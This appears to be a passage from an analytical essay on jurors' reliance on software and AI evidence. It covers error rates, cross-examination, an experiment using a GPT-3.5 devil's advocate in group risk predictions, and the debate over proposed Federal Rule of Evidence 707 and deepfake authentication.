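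The warning in the draft guidance is vaguer than the New Jersey instruction, which at least described what a good identification looks like. It gives jurors nothing to check, so it could easily lower their trust in sound and flawed results alike. The guidance cites no experiment on the wording. The warning may also address the wrong problem, because Koehler and colleagues found that jurors were impressed by the examiner's experience but not by sophisticated technology.

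The same document has better material for an instruction in its list of questions for the judge to ask about an AI system. These include whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. A judge could give the jury such questions along with the evidence relevant to each. For a DNA mixture, jurors could compare the number of contributors in the sample with the numbers in the validation studies. This would be closer to the slides than to a warning, but jurors would still need to have heard the facts from a witness.

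### How much an error rate should matter

Telling jurors how often a method goes wrong sounds like the obvious remedy, but the right response depends on how strong the evidence appears to be. Suppose that a DNA result has a one in a billion chance of occurring by coincidence if the suspect is not the source. Suppose also that a laboratory mistake, such as a sample mix-up, would wrongly implicate such a suspect once in 1,000 cases. If the laboratory always reports a true source correctly, the likelihood ratio for its report is roughly

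1 ÷ (chance of coincidence + rate of false matches).

Here the chance of coincidence is so small that it hardly affects the answer. The report is about 1,000 times, rather than a billion times, more probable if the suspect is the source than if he or she is not. With prior odds of 1 to 100, this lower ratio reduces the probability that the suspect is the source from almost 100% to about 91%.

For a much weaker technique, one that would implicate one innocent person in ten by coincidence, the same error rate lowers the likelihood ratio only from 10 to 9.9, a drop of 1%. It divides the likelihood ratio of the DNA evidence by about a million, so a juror who responds by discounting both results equally has misunderstood the error rate.

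In Schweitzer's Arizona experiment, which included deliberation, jurors heard only a general admission that the fingerprint evidence was fallible, and it made the evidence more credible to them. This suggests that a simple admission of fallibility is unlikely to produce the right response. An actual error rate would be more informative, but jurors would also have to be told how to combine it with the impressive number from the software, because few people would work that out unaided.

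### Cross-examination and the second expert

In *Barefoot*, the Supreme Court trusted the defence to expose weak testimony by calling its own expert. The experiments suggest that an opposing expert exposes weak testimony less reliably than a cross-examination that shows jurors exactly what is wrong with it.

Salerno and her co-authors, whose jurors deliberated, provide the best evidence that cross-examination can help jurors. It worked by exposing specific flaws in one expert's study, such as its missing control group, rather than by attacking fees or credentials. The same juries heard both experts, so the improvement reflected greater sensitivity to the quality of the evidence rather than general suspicion of experts.

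Opposing experts have worked less well as a safeguard. In Levett and Kovera's work, opposing experts made mock jurors sceptical even of good evidence. In Krauss and Sales's experiment, where participants also decided alone, neither an opposing expert nor cross-examination removed the advantage of clinical testimony.

One explanation is that jurors can use a specific flaw in their deliberations. "There was no control group" is a short argument that one juror can repeat and another can assess. If two experts contradict each other, jurors who cannot judge between them have some reason to trust both less. An opposing expert can also make a specific point, but someone on the jury has to be able to restate it. In the Delaware experiment, the defence expert's valid point about heteroplasmy fared badly because the prosecutor had offered a simpler but wrong answer.

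To challenge software evidence, a cross-examiner needs to identify a flaw, which may require access to the program, its validation studies and its records. Cross-examination, the best safeguard in the jury experiments, therefore depends on what the defence can obtain before the trial. It also depends on having a witness who can answer the questions, because a technician who only operates the system may not know how it fails.

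### A chatbot that argues back

In a 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues tried putting the objections into the group discussion. They had previously found that groups relied too readily on COMPAS predictions. This time, 350 people in 120 groups, mostly of three, predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a private prediction and then saw one from an algorithm called RiskComp. After a text discussion, members voted again and the majority decided, so these groups had less need of the algorithm to break ties than those in the first experiment.

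The researchers built a weakness into RiskComp by training it without any Black defendants who had fewer than ten earlier offences. In the pool for the group task, it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. Participants could not have learned this from the practice cases, because none involved a Black defendant with a short record. The algorithm was right on 75% of those cases. Jurors could face a similar problem with a program that works well in general but not on people like the defendant.

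Some groups also had a devil's advocate, a participant whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, played the part. It came in four variants:

| | Against the algorithm | Against the group's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the start | Three short criticisms of the algorithm's prediction | Three short criticisms of the majority's first prediction |
| Throughout | Replies to members who sided with the algorithm | Replies to members who sided with the majority |

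Only the advocate that kept arguing against the algorithm made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate (p = 0.047). The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations. Because each prediction is either right or wrong, this is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly one extra correct answer for every two groups that each judged eight defendants.

None of the four variants reliably changed how often groups followed the algorithm when it was wrong. The advocate that criticised the algorithm only at the start may have made groups follow it slightly more often when it was right (p = 0.062). A group that hears three weak objections may conclude that the prediction has withstood criticism, which could explain this surprising result. Something similar may have happened when the fingerprint examiner admitted that mistakes were possible.

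These results are weak evidence. Comparing four variants with the control groups on three measures makes 12 tests, and if the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 nearly half the time. The improvement in accuracy also came mainly from the kinds of defendants on whom the researchers had trained RiskComp, so the advocate did little to expose the hidden weakness. A newer model might produce better objections than GPT-3.5-turbo, but it would still need information that reveals the flaw, and the eight facts about each defendant did not include what was missing from the training data.

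People who dealt with the most effective advocate made the most accurate decisions but gave their own performance and their group's teamwork the lowest ratings. The Delaware jurors, by contrast, liked the notebooks and other aids more than their test scores justified. Jurors' feelings about a safeguard therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether it helps.

A court is unlikely to let a chatbot into the jury room. The chatbot's nearest equivalent is a defence expert, but the expert speaks before deliberation begins, like the advocates that offered criticisms only at the start, and cannot correct a juror who later misremembers the testimony. Letting jurors question witnesses during the trial would at least clear up some confusion before they deliberate. According to Furman, the committee once drafted safeguards for judges who allow such questions but did not propose them as a rule, because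 some members of its oversight body feared encouraging the practice. The safeguards went into a handbook for federal trial judges instead.

### Keeping weak results out of court

If jurors cannot reliably tell good software results from bad ones, a judge can try to exclude the bad ones. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires judges to screen expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and reflects reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

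Rule 702 clearly covers an analyst who uses software to reach an opinion. It less clearly covers output presented without an expert, such as facial recognition results reported by a police officer who ran the search but does not know how the system works. In the abstract of a forthcoming article, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

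The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such output to the same standard as expert testimony. The committee published a first version in August 2025 that covered all "machine-generated" evidence. Many people thought this was too broad, so the revised draft refers instead to artificial intelligence. It also requires the party offering the output to notify the other side and, ordinarily, to provide an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough.

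Much of the evidence that researchers have shown mock juries would be unaffected by the new rule. Analysts present DNA mixtures and psychologists present Static-99R scores, so Rule 702 already applies to their testimony. The new rule would matter more for facial recognition and for newer tools that lay witnesses can operate.

### The argument over Rule 707

The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Commenters disagreed partly over whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice told the committee that the problem had not appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were seeing such evidence now. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need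 no expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who is connected to whom.

LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis. That is a good argument when an expert testifies, but it does not address Bellin's police officer. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

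*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) raised a more worrying objection, that the published text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. By describing how to get AI output admitted without an expert, the rule might invite lawyers to try. Law professor Andrea Roth, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, answered that "the status quo already allows this". Roth's reply is convincing as far as admissibility goes, because a party that can already avoid Rule 702 gains nothing from having to meet its standard.

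The objection has more force when applied to the jury. The committee considered a version requiring an expert at trial as well as before the judge, but preferred one without the trial requirement. Under the preferred draft, an expert could satisfy the judge before trial, and jurors could then receive the output with nobody to cross-examine. The draft guidance acknowledges this drawback and offers the general warning as a partial remedy. The experiments suggest that the warning is a poor substitute for cross-examination, since specific cross-examination has improved jurors' sensitivity and general warnings have mostly failed to. The stricter version, however, would have left little difference between Rule 707 and Rule 702.

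As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is not in force. In May, the committee decided not to put the revised draft out for another round of comment until it had heard from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. It scheduled its autumn meeting for October 15, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). In September, a U.S. Courts (2026) report listed the rule only as under continued consideration. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

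### What a judge can find out

A judge has practical advantages over a jury. Jurors see one case, hear only what the two sides choose to present, and cannot obtain a validation study themselves. A judge can read the study, hear from experts before the trial and require the party offering the evidence to fill gaps. The committee's questions include whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the other side and independent evaluators have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result, unless an expert can explain how the system was trained and show that it rarely makes mistakes.

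Screening can reduce over-reliance without changing jurors. Imagine that lawyers offer 100 software results, 20 of them flawed, and that judges exclude 15 of the flawed results and eight of the sound ones. Jurors then hear 77 results, of which five are flawed. The share of flawed results has fallen from 20% to about 6%, so even jurors who trust every result equally will be misled less often. However, jurors also never hear the eight excluded sound results, some of which might have cleared a defendant.

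Excluding evidence before trial works only if judges can tell sound results from flawed ones. A judge who excluded 23 results at random would leave the share of flawed ones at about 20%. The defence lawyers whom Jin and Salehi interviewed thought judges too trusting of probabilistic genotyping. If they are right, judges can make the same mistake as jurors, and a judge who makes it before the trial denies jurors a useful warning.

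The committee is also considering a stronger role for judges in disputes over deepfakes. At present, a witness who says "I recognise the people in that video" may be enough to send a disputed recording to the jury. Under a draft addition to Rule 901, the side that objects would first have to produce actual evidence that the recording was fabricated with AI. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the recording is more likely than not to be authentic. The change may not be urgent, since only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced such a challenge.

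The deepfake draft also addresses the danger of too much suspicion. If lawyers can argue that no video is trustworthy, guilty defendants may benefit from doubts about genuine recordings, an effect known as the liar's dividend. The draft guidance cites a case in which a court excluded a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing connected it to the messages in dispute. The same standard is sensible for attacks on software, since evidence that a program fails on samples like the one in the case helps jurors tell strong results from weak ones in a way that general evidence of computer error does not.

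### What jurors may read into a judge's decision

Screening can also make the surviving evidence look better than it is. Jurors may reason that a judge would not have admitted an unsound result. That would be partly justified in the example of 100 results, because screening raises the share of sound results from 80% to about 94%. But jurors cannot see how carefully the judge checked, so they may draw the same conclusion whether the judge examined a program for two days, assumed that all DNA software is alike, or admitted the output through the gap that Rule 707 is meant to close.

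Even a judge's careful decision to admit expert evidence means less than jurors might think. Under Rule 702, the judge has to find only that the method is more likely than not reliable. A judge who sees a 40% chance that it is unreliable can still admit the evidence and leave the defence to challenge it. If jurors take the judge's decision as assurance that the evidence is accurate, the judge and jury are each relying on the other to catch mistakes.

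Deliberation may not do much to correct the assumption that admitted evidence must be reliable, because all 12 jurors saw the judge admit it. A juror can easily argue that the judge wouldn't have allowed unreliable evidence, and the others have no way to check. The committee suggests instructing jurors not to trust a result merely because it came from a machine, but its instruction doesn't explain that the judge has decided only that they may hear the evidence.
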